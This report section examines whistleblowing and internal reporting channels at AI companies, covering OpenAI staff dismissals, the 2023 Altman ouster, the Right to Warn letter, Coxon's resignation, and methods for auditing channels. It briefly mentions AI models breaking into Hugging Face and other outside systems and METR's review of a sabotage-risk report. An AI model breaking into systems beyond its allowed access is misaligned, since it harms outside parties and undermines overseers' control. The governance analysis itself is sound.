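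But some safety research requires sharing information. An evaluator investigating a break-in needs records that the company would never publish, and someone has to decide, often quickly, what to hand over. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies while the Hugging Face investigation was under way. When policies are unfinished, even a careful employee might break a rule that nobody had explained. There is also a risk that someone careless might give away real secrets and claim that the rules were unclear.

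A confidentiality breach is a convenient pretext for dismissing an employee who raised safety concerns. If a company searches months of messages from almost anyone who works with outsiders, it will probably find something that person should not have sent. The breach may be real even if the company would have ignored it in an employee who had not criticized the company. To determine whether it would have, an investigator has to look at how the company treated uncritical employees who shared similar material. The same comparison matters in a retaliation lawsuit.

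A company could prevent many of these disputes by naming someone who can approve disclosures to evaluators within a day and who keeps a record of each decision. The company could not reasonably fire an employee for sending information covered by a written approval. An employee who bypassed the process would find it harder to argue that the rules were unclear.

### What evidence would settle each case

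Outsiders can't check a company's reasons for dismissing someone because the company holds most of the records. Employees usually lose access to their messages on the day they leave, and may break a confidentiality agreement if they publish any they have kept.

| Employee | Main question in dispute | Most useful evidence | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Did OpenAI dismiss him because of the memo? | The written warning, if there was one; notes of the dismissal meeting; the document he shared | OpenAI's board; Aschenbrenner, if he kept copies |
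| Beiermeister | Did she discriminate, and would OpenAI have dismissed another executive for the same conduct? | The complaint and its date; the investigator's findings; the outcomes of similar complaints | An outside investigator who can protect the other employee's privacy |
| Kim | Did Ba dismiss him for his complaints? | Ba's messages from the preceding weeks; Kim's appraisals; Musk's instructions on safety testing | The court, if the case gets that far |
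| Korbak | Did his messages to METR break a rule that applied at the time? | The messages; dated copies of the rules | OpenAI's board; METR, for the messages it received |
| Balesni | Had senior people approved what he shared? | The material he sent; the accounts of directors and managers | An outside investigator hired by the SSC |
| Wang | Did she open the email by accident and report it promptly? | Her requests to IT; the mailbox's access log; her message to the executive | OpenAI's board |

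Wang's case should be the easiest of the three to check, since most of the evidence would be timestamped. OpenAI has mostly discussed the cases together, but an investigator should judge each one separately, because the company might have had good grounds for one dismissal and not another.

Kim's lawsuit is the only one of these disputes known to be before a court that can order a company to hand over its records. The public may still learn little, because many employment cases settle confidentially.

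### The effect on colleagues

Korbak, Wang and Balesni say their former colleagues have become afraid to speak and work as they did before. Wang concluded that anyone at OpenAI who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why", but OpenAI's leaders told staff the opposite.

No published survey shows how OpenAI's employees reacted. The three had an obvious reason to stress the harm their dismissals had done, but the dismissals could deter colleagues from helping evaluators whether or not the three are right. Colleagues have good reason to be afraid if OpenAI dismissed them for helping evaluators. If it dismissed them for serious leaks that it won't describe, colleagues still can't tell which conduct to avoid, so their safest course is to tell outsiders as little as possible. An evaluator might then wait a week for a record that an engineer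 would once have sent the same afternoon.

A company can reduce this fear without publishing a former employee's file. It can give the person written reasons that name the rule and the conduct that broke it, so they can answer a specific charge. It can also show remaining staff examples of what they may and may not share. The SSC could ask OpenAI for a plan to reduce the fear while the facts of the three dismissals are in dispute, much as the NRC did at Watts Bar.

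## Why AI employees go public instead of to the board

Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies but published it. Other AI employees have gone to the press or social media, apparently without writing to the directors. They know that in November 2023 OpenAI's directors acted on complaints from senior staff and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

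### The complaint about Sam Altman

In the autumn of 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked for the company: Altman, president Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner, and Tasha McCauley.

Sutskever described his part under oath in October 2025, in testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. At the independent directors' request, he had written them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

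Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She said in 2024 that she had never approached the board about Altman and had only answered directors who asked her. So the directors were partly seeking out information themselves, which no AI company's published reporting procedure requires them to do.

Some of the directors' doubts concerned safety reviews. According to *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before an internal safety board had approved it. Altman and Brockman did not mention this during a six-hour board meeting, and a director learned of it from an employee in the hallway afterward. This resembles the case of the engineer and the skipped test, and the employee could raise the issue without a formal channel because they had a chance to speak to a director.

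On November 17 Sutskever and the three outside directors fired Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. About 500 of some 770 employees first signed a letter demanding that the directors resign, and the total had passed 700 by Monday afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). They threatened to move to Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. Both Murati and Sutskever signed, according to Gulf News. According to Fortune (2023), the threat of mass departures finally brought Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley then left the board, while D'Angelo stayed.

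The employees may have signed for several reasons. Many were loyal to Altman, and the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* argues that most of them wanted to work at a conventional startup rather than at the cautious organization the board was supposed to protect.

People still disagree about whether OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over safety. Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues reported in *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI ‘Safety’* that the dismissal followed arguments among employees over whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted over product safety or the pace of development. Both accounts could be largely right. If directors depend on the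 chief executive to tell them whether a model has passed its safety review, they can't oversee safety once they stop believing him.

The complaint reached the directors and they acted on it, but they had not prepared for the aftermath. WilmerHale found that the board had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or advance notice to the people most affected. Sutskever testified that he had relied on Murati for claims he had not checked, and blamed the rush on the board's inexperience. A board in this position should question firsthand witnesses before it acts and prepare reasons it can share with staff the same day. When OpenAI announced WilmerHale's findings, it also promised an anonymous whistleblower hotline, presumably the Integrity Line.

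### The reported letter about Q*

On November 22, 2023, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before Altman's dismissal to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. Reuters linked the letter to Q*, a model that could solve grade-school math problems. Such a letter would be a better example of a board-level safety report than Sutskever's memo, because the researchers, unlike Sutskever, were not directors.

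The evidence for this account is weak. Reuters relied on two unnamed people and had not seen the letter. One of them said Murati had acknowledged it in a message to staff, but OpenAI said her message only alerted staff to press stories, without commenting on their accuracy. A source told *The Verge* that the board never received a letter about such a breakthrough. WilmerHale's conclusion also makes it unlikely that such a letter led to the dismissal.

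Q* seems to have been a real project, because Altman later called the report an "unfortunate leak". But nobody has published the letter or acknowledged writing it, so the letter is poor evidence of how OpenAI's board treats warnings from researchers.

### The exit agreements and "A Right to Warn"

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

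Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known the documents allowed it. Piper then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI that power. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not hold them to the promise.

Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" on June 4. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. Companies have met some of their four requests.

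| What the letter asked companies to do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Not to forbid criticism about risks, or take away vested equity because of it | Largely met at OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both given up or limited such agreements |
| To provide a verifiably anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent organization | Partly met: both companies take anonymous reports and some reach directors, but no independent organization receives them |
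| To support open criticism, as long as employees protect trade secrets | Uneven: many employees criticize their companies openly, but OpenAI's recent dismissals may deter others |
| Not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | Not met by any company's published promise, though European law protects some disclosures of this kind |

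The word "verifiably" matters in the second request. OpenAI promises not to trace anonymous reporters through technical records, but employees have no way to check whether it keeps that promise. A company could let an outside security firm examine its reporting system and publish what the firm finds.

Many people who disagree with their company leave without signing anything. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on AI's long-term risks had left within several months. Some had first argued their case inside the company. Jan Leike, who co-led the superalignment team with Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership (Fortune, 2025). A hotline to the same executives would have added nothing, because they had already heard his objections.

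### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon spent about three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On September 8, 2026, he announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that both were racing to build AI that improves itself, and that the people building it sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

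*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Coxon as saying that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff had, but they thought they had to get there first because nobody else would be as careful. Coxon suggested that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, and urged other researchers to call for different conditions.

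He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its safety policy. He told Axios in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he considered Anthropic by far the more responsible of the two companies.

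Neither Coxon nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly whether he first took his concerns to an executive or a director. He did prepare for a large audience. *The Wall Street Journal* published an article quoting him 18 minutes before his first post (paddo, *I Agree With Jacob*, 2026).

He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he had less opportunity than most to learn how its board worked or to try to change its plans. But he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it hard to argue that he acted for money, although he still had equity in OpenAI.

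Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team, added that more senior employees were more concerned. Their statements made Coxon's claim about what insiders believe much more credible than it would have been from one departing researcher, though they don't show that the beliefs are correct.

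Anthropic said in an official statement that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. On September 13 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Amodei had published an essay the day before in favor of pacing AI development, but he wrote that this did not mean halting model training. He and Coxon therefore agreed about the danger but not about what Anthropic should do.

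Congress reacted within days. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to pause advanced AI. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee, and Representative Ted Lieu promoted an existing bill to require a "kill switch". House Republican leaders showed no urgency. One senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong and told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

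### The petition on pacing AI development

In July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. It explains that no company or country wants to slow down alone, because its competitors might not.

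A July 28 copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. The total later passed 1,300. The figure of 394 OpenAI employees in Korbak and colleagues' October letter probably comes from a later count of the same petition.

The statement asks for less than a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said that they did not want a pause but wanted one to be possible (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers include Amodei, several other Anthropic founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI also endorsed the idea, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Since the leadership agreed, the fact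 that OpenAI did not punish hundreds of signers is little evidence of how it treats employees who oppose its plans.

Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, almost a quarter, did not give their names. Some may have wanted privacy, but others may have feared consequences even though their leaders had signed the same statement.

A petition protects employees in a way that a report can't, because a company would find it hard to fire hundreds of people at once. It can also influence the company. When Anthropic explained its decision to pause some work after its models had broken into outside systems, it mentioned that many employees had signed the letter, according to Fortune (2026). Employees can apply similar pressure without a petition. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes one such dispute with Brockman, based on internal Slack messages. A petition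 has to be general enough for hundreds of people to accept, however, so it is a poor way to report that one team skipped one test.

### When the board supports the strategy, or can't change it

The cases suggest that people go to directors when they expect them to be receptive. Sutskever waited for a favorable majority before acting. Coxon had much less reason to expect one at Anthropic, which was founded on the theory that careful developers should stay at the front and has Amodei on its board. Even a perfect reporting channel would have taken Coxon's objection to people who had already considered it and decided to go ahead.

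Former OpenAI employees faced a similar problem in 2025, when they opposed a restructuring plan that the company's board had approved. They joined a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan and keep the nonprofit in control. OpenAI replied that its board had been "very clear" that the nonprofit would be strengthened, Fortune reports. Within weeks, after discussions with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The letter was only one of several pressures on the company, but it went to officials who could block the plan.

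Sometimes a board can't grant an employee's request even if it agrees. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that see a possible need to slow down but would lose too much by doing it alone. Anthropic's directors could stop Anthropic's training runs, but not those of OpenAI or a Chinese company. People who want all companies to slow down together have good reason to address governments and voters.

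This is the best explanation for Coxon's resignation and the petition. It is a poor fit for the engineer's skipped test, because the directors probably have not approved skipping it and can order the test themselves.

A board could do more to address disagreements about strategy. Twice a year, for example, the outside directors could collect staff's main objections anonymously and answer them in writing. An employee who still disagreed would at least know that the directors had understood the objection.

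### Dangers that break no policy

Coxon did not allege a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy, so Anthropic's published channel would not have covered his concern. He could have written to a director or commented on a risk report, but neither would have guaranteed an answer.

At OpenAI, by contrast, any good-faith concern that the technology could cause harm counts as an AI safety concern. If Coxon had raised the same objection there, the compliance team would have had to review it, but would probably have treated the pace of development as a decision that the right people had already made. The broader definition would have let him submit a report but might not have changed the outcome.

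The 2023 complaint also went beyond breaches of written policy. Much of it was about whether colleagues could believe Altman. The directors considered it anyway because Sutskever could go to them directly. The scope of a formal channel therefore matters most to people who don't already know a director.

### Filtering and distrust

Sutskever tried to keep Altman from seeing his memo, which supports the idea that insiders expect executives to intercept or bury reports. He could bypass executives because he was a director himself. Directors faced the same problem with the GPT-4 test in India, which executives did not tell them about during a six-hour meeting.

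There is no sign that anyone filtered a report from Coxon or the petition's signers. Filtering better explains why the "Right to Warn" signers wanted a route to the board than why they published a letter. Most of them had left their companies by then, so a hotline for current staff would have been of little use to them.

Some employees probably went public in 2024 partly because they did not know about the internal channel. OpenAI's hotline was a few months old, and the company had not published its policy. That explanation is less convincing for people who worked there in 2026, though surveys of insiders are better evidence on this than a few prominent cases. Distrust is easier to understand, because an employee who remembers that three of the four directors who dismissed Altman soon lost their seats may doubt that the present directors would risk theirs.

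### Whether publicity works faster

Publicity gets a response quickly, but the response often changes less than the person wanted.

| What people did | How quickly others responded | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever sent his memo to directors | Within weeks, they dismissed Altman | Altman returned after five days, with a new board |
| Piper reported on OpenAI's exit agreements | The next day, Altman apologized | OpenAI released former employees within a week |
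| Former employees wrote to two attorneys general | Within weeks, OpenAI revised its plan | The nonprofit kept control |
| Coxon posted on X | Within a day, colleagues agreed publicly | More debate in Congress, but no new law or halt to training |

Publicity worked most clearly against OpenAI's exit agreements. The documents proved the complaint, the practice embarrassed the company, and OpenAI gave up little by dropping it. Coxon's first post had 169 million views by September 13, according to paddo, but Anthropic could lose its market position by doing what he asked, and outsiders had nothing specific to check.

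These cases can't show how often internal reports succeed, because the public mostly hears from employees whose internal reports failed or who never made one. If an engineer tells a director about a missing test and the director has it run before the launch, people outside the company may never hear of it.

### The case for going inside first

An employee with a specific, fixable concern should usually raise it internally first. Directors can delay a release the same day, while a newspaper article can only pressure them to do so. Colleagues may also know something that resolves the concern, and a mistaken internal report is much easier to withdraw than a mistaken post that millions of people have read.

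An employee who reports internally can also point to confidential evidence. Coxon could tell the public that people at Anthropic were frightened, but he could not have published unreleased test results to show whether their fear was justified. A director can ask to see those results. A dated internal report also makes it harder for executives to claim later that nobody warned them, and in some places it strengthens the legal case for going public afterward.

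The engineer could raise the concern internally first without waiting indefinitely, by asking for an answer before the release date and telling a regulator at the same time. Taking a concern to the directors will achieve little if it is about them or if they have already considered and rejected it.

### What companies need to keep confidential

Confidentiality protects trade secrets and dangerous technical details, and it also helps internal debate. People, including those who want to argue against a launch, speak more freely if they don't expect to read their words in a newspaper.

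The "Right to Warn" signers agreed that employees should protect trade secrets as long as a proper process for raising concerns exists, and asked for protection for publishing confidential information only after such a process had failed. Companies could reasonably worry about who decides that it has failed, since an employee who disagrees with the outcome may believe it has even when the directors examined the concern carefully. A company could reduce this problem by setting a deadline for the board's answer and letting an outside reviewer decide whether the answer addressed the concern.

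None of these reasons justifies an agreement like OpenAI's old one, which prohibited criticism as well as the disclosure of secrets. Saying "I think this company is moving too fast" gives a competitor or a terrorist nothing useful. If employees can say that in public without losing their jobs or shares, they also have some reason to believe that the company will treat them fairly when they report something in private.

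## How to check whether a channel is used and trusted

Outsiders seldom hear about concerns that directors settle quietly, and AI companies publish almost nothing about how their internal channels are used. Finding out whether a channel works therefore requires reading the company's files and questioning its staff, which is mainly a job for directors and the auditors they hire.

### What the companies have published

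One of the few public statements about whether employees use these channels comes from Anthropic. In 2025 the evaluator METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe. METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that related to sabotage risks or the measures against them.

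That statement is narrower than saying there were no reports, because it would still have been true if someone had reported a skipped biological weapons test. METR had planned to check some of Anthropic's other answers by interviewing staff, but had completed only one interview when it published, so the only evidence for the statement is Anthropic's word. METR published four more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between March and November 2026. If every review asked the same question and printed the answer, outsiders could compare the answers over time.

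Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) doesn't require the company to publish a count of reports. Even when an investigation confirms a report and finds a material safety risk, telling the public is optional. The RSP's change log gives no count either. In an October 2024 entry, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of the policy's first version, including a round of tests that finished three days late. It found these in its own review and did not mention whether an employee had reported any of them.

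OpenAI does not appear to have published figures for its Integrity Line, although Senator Warren's office asked for them in August 2024. Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral do not appear to have published figures for their channels either. The summaries that California's Attorney General must produce from 2027 will cover reports to the state, not reports inside companies.

Somewhat more information is available on how the channels are designed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) prints companies' answers to 16 questions from the institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI. None of the questions covers the number of reports a company receives. The Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer. The other four companies (OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) all chose the strongest answer on independence, which was that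 the people who handle reports can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval.

Their other answers differed. xAI's policy explicitly covered only breaches of law. OpenAI and xAI had no deadlines, though OpenAI has since added some for misconduct. One company, apparently Google DeepMind, promised an outcome within 90 days and let people who had reported concerns go to a regulator if it missed a deadline. OpenAI told the institute that staff could report to a board member or a board committee, but its current policy lists neither option.

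These are companies' descriptions of themselves. A director can test them by asking when the compliance team last hired an outside expert, who approved the bill, and how many employees have written to a director in the past year.

### What AI employees say about their channels

No survey with a published sample size appears to show whether AI employees know about their companies' channels or trust them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative wrote in *AI Companies*, its announcement of a 2025 campaign, that its research showed many AI employees "don't know, understand, or trust" their companies' systems, but it gave no numbers. People willing to talk to a whistleblowing group probably trust their employers less than their colleagues do, so the finding may not apply to most AI employees.

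AIWI has also designed an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, which includes questions about awareness. No results appear to be public. AIWI tries to keep out impostors by recruiting through controlled entry points, asking about trivial details that only insiders would know, and monitoring metadata on how people complete the form. Some check of this kind is necessary, but employees who are afraid of being identified may well leave the survey when they read about the metadata, and the results would then overstate staff trust.

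Published cases can't replace a survey. AIWI looked at six publicly named whistleblowers and found that all six used internal channels before going outside, and that some change at the company followed each time. But people whose companies fixed the problem at once seldom become known as whistleblowers, so these six cases can't show what usually happens.

### The campaign to publish policies and results

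AIWI launched its "Publish Your Policies" campaign in Washington on National Whistleblower Day in July 2025, with more than 30 supporters, including Transparency International, the Government Accountability Project and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to *Call on AI Companies*, five of the six companies the campaign targeted had not published a whistleblowing policy at the time. By December, after Anthropic released its procedure for RSP reports, four still had not.

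The campaign defines two levels of transparency. Level 1 requires a company to publish its whole policy, including who is protected, what they can report, how investigations work and what options they have outside the company. Level 2 requires regular public reports on how the system performs, such as how many reports the company received, how many it resolved and what it improved as a result. AIWI also suggests tracking the share of anonymous reports, the rate of retaliation and how satisfied the people who made reports were with the process.

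No AI company had reached Level 2 by December 2025. AIWI thought Anthropic might be the first, because it had committed to monitoring its system and had already given METR some information about how the system was used. Transformer reported that OpenAI had not committed to Level 2.

AIWI has so far evaluated what the policies say. It judged OpenAI's 2024 policy against Transparency International's principles and the EU Whistleblower Directive, and found seven problems likely to deter well-informed insiders, including the legal team's control of the process. OpenAI's 2026 policy dealt with several of these, but AIWI still expected some insiders to avoid the channel, especially for reports about senior leaders. AIWI's first comments on Anthropic's policy mostly list points to clarify. *AI labs' internal channels*, AIWI's comparison of seven developers, found wide differences in scope, protection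 from retaliation and the independence of reviews.

Level 1 is easy to justify because, as AIWI points out, a whistleblowing policy contains no trade secrets. Companies in other industries already publish theirs, including ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and the Dutch bank ABN Amro.

Level 2 is harder. If a company discloses that it received one report about biological weapons testing in the spring, the ten people on that team may be able to guess who wrote it. Executives who know that the press will see the total may also discourage reports. A company can protect employees' identities by publishing once a year, in broad categories, and writing "fewer than five" for small numbers. It can reduce executives' incentive to discourage reports by also publishing how many reached a director, which shows how the company treated reports as well as how many it received.

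### What a year without safety reports means

Suppose a company with 4,000 employees receives 1.5 reports of all kinds per 100 employees each year, or 60 reports. This rate is an assumption, and an auditor should replace it with a current benchmark for companies of similar size. At the NHS guardians' rate, the company would receive about 90.

Suppose also that 2% of reports concern catastrophic safety. This assumption has less support than the previous one, because no AI company publishes the share. The company would then expect 1.2 such reports a year. If reports arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of receiving none in a year is e^(−1.2), or about 30%. The table shows how much that chance depends on the assumed share.

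| Share of reports about catastrophic safety | Expected per year | Chance of none in one year | Chance of none in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.3 | 74% | 41% |
| 1% | 0.6 | 55% | 17% |
| 2% | 1.2 | 30% | 3% |
| 5% | 3.0 | 5% | 0.01% |

If a director initially sees a 10% chance that the channel blocks every safety report, a year in which none arrives should raise that estimate to about 27%, assuming the 2% share. That is enough to justify a closer look but not an accusation. After three such years, the estimate should be about 80%, or only 21% if the true share is 0.5%.

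Reports are also not fully independent. One skipped test may prompt several people to report in the same week, and then nobody reports anything for two years. If safety reports usually came in pairs, the chance of a year with no reports would rise from 30% to 55%. Anthropic's statement to METR covered only sabotage, which is one part of catastrophic safety, so Anthropic would probably have received no such reports whether or not the channel worked.

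By contrast, a company that expects 60 reports of all kinds will almost certainly receive at least one. If it receives none, people don't know about the channel, can't get through or don't dare to use it, or the company isn't recording what they send. Directors should treat that as an emergency.

### Sending test reports

An auditor can start by sending a test report and seeing where it goes. A single test can reveal faults like the dead telephone lines that Soltes found, but learning whether a report reaches the right people takes longer.

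An outside director and a lawyer should approve each test in writing, partly because EU countries must penalize people who knowingly report false information. The test report should describe an invented problem, such as a missing test on a model close to release, in enough detail to investigate but without accusing a real person. At OpenAI, the auditor would check whether the compliance team treated the problem as misconduct or as a safety concern, and whether the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) heard about it. At Anthropic, a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct should reach a board member. Testing that route would mean accusing a real executive, so the auditor should tell that executive afterward and clear the record.

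The director has to end the exercise before it delays a real launch or takes up days of an investigator's time. Employees should know that tests happen every year, though not when. Otherwise they may feel tricked if they find out about one.

A channel can pass a test and still not work. Compliance staff may recognize that the project in a test complaint is invented and handle it with unusual care. They may also be honest about an invented problem but much less honest about a complaint that could stop a product launch the chief executive wants. And because the auditor who sends the test has nothing to fear, the test can't show whether a frightened engineer would use the channel.

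### Counting reports and timing the answers

The auditor should get the list of reports directly from the hotline vendor and add those that arrived by email or in person. The compliance team's spreadsheet may leave some out, even by accident. The auditor should then count the reports by subject, by department and by whether the reporter gave a name. Informal questions should be counted separately, without names, since the board may never hear of them otherwise.

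A low number of reports can be a good sign, because fewer people need a hotline at a company where an engineer can raise a doubt in the team's chat and get a proper answer within the hour. A high number may come from one bad supervisor. If 60 reports are expected, the yearly total would often vary between about 45 and 75 by chance alone, so a fall from 62 to 50 needs no other explanation.

A low share of anonymous reports may mean that people trust the system enough to give their names, which is how AIWI interprets it, but it may also mean that the most frightened people send nothing at all. Among the cases that NHS guardians recorded, the anonymous share fell between 2019/20 and 2023/24, but so did the share of people who would speak up again.

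The auditor can measure speed as the time to an acknowledgement, to the first real question from an investigator, and to a decision. The law or the company's own policy may set limits for some of these. An average can hide a single case that took five months. For safety reports about an upcoming release, the number answered before the release matters more. Staff who know they are being timed can close cases too early, so an outside expert should reread a sample of the cases that closed fastest and those that investigators rejected.

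### Comparing the reports with what the board saw

For this check, the auditor looks for each safety report in the board's papers and records whether it is there, how long it took to arrive, and whether a director who read the summary would have understood the problem. At Anthropic, every noncompliance report should appear in a quarterly update, so any missing report is a breach of the RSP. Anthropic's yearly outside review could include this comparison. At OpenAI, where escalation is discretionary, the auditor would ask why the compliance team sent some concerns to the SSC and not others.

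The auditor can also work backward from known failures. Anthropic's four admitted shortfalls in 2024 and the cases of model misbehavior that OpenAI published in September 2026 would be good starting points. If an employee noticed one of these problems earlier, the auditor can find out whom they told and where the message stopped. If several people noticed and nobody reported it, the channel has a problem that counting reports would not reveal. Hindsight can mislead, because a remark that seems like a clear warning after a failure may have been one of a hundred similar remarks.

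The comparison covers only what someone wrote down. If a manager talked an engineer out of reporting, there is no file to find.

METR's work with Anthropic suggests two ways to check a company's official answers. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses, to compare the two accounts. It also asked Anthropic to let staff read those responses, which gives them a chance to object to anything they know is wrong. Follow-up questions also helped. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

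### Asking staff

A staff survey can reach the people who never report. The most useful questions are about what people have done:

- In the past year, did you see something that you thought someone should report?
- Did you report it, and to whom?
- If not, why not?

If 200 people saw a problem and 40 reported it, the company has a reporting rate of 20% that it can try to improve. When asked about the future, as in "Would you report a safety violation by your manager?", people usually say they would report more often than they actually do. These questions are still worth asking about the manager, the chief executive and the directors separately, because employees may trust the channel only for reports about people below a certain level.

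A low response rate can make a survey's results hard to interpret. If 40% of staff answer and 90% of them say they trust the channel, the share of all staff who trust it could be anywhere from 36% to 96%, and people who distrust the company have the most reason not to reply. An outside firm should run the survey and withhold results for small teams. The questions also need careful wording. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticized an Anthropic staff survey on a different subject, how employees use the company's models, for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Private interviews with a random sample can then test the survey's findings, as they did before the restart at Millstone.

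### What happens to reporters afterward

Retaliation can be slow, so the last check runs for a year or two after each report. The auditor compares reporters' pay, share grants, appraisals, promotions and departures with those of colleagues in similar jobs who made no report. Share grants need particular attention, as does access to important projects, which an employee can lose without any change in pay.

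Comparing departure rates will seldom settle whether people who reported concerns faced retaliation. Suppose 60 people reported under their own names, and 15% of comparable staff leave each year. Nine departures in a year would be normal, and 15 or more would happen by chance about 3% of the time, so the comparison can detect only severe retaliation. It is no use for the one or two people a year who report a catastrophic risk. For them, the auditor has to read the file and talk to the person, including after they have left. A departure alone doesn't show retaliation, because some reporters will have left for better jobs and some may have been struggling at work before they reported anything.

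The check can't follow anonymous reporters, who may be the ones most at risk. It also requires a list of everyone who gave their name, which a manager could use to retaliate. An outside auditor should keep that list, destroy it when the follow-up ends, and give the board only totals and individual cases that the reporter has agreed to share.
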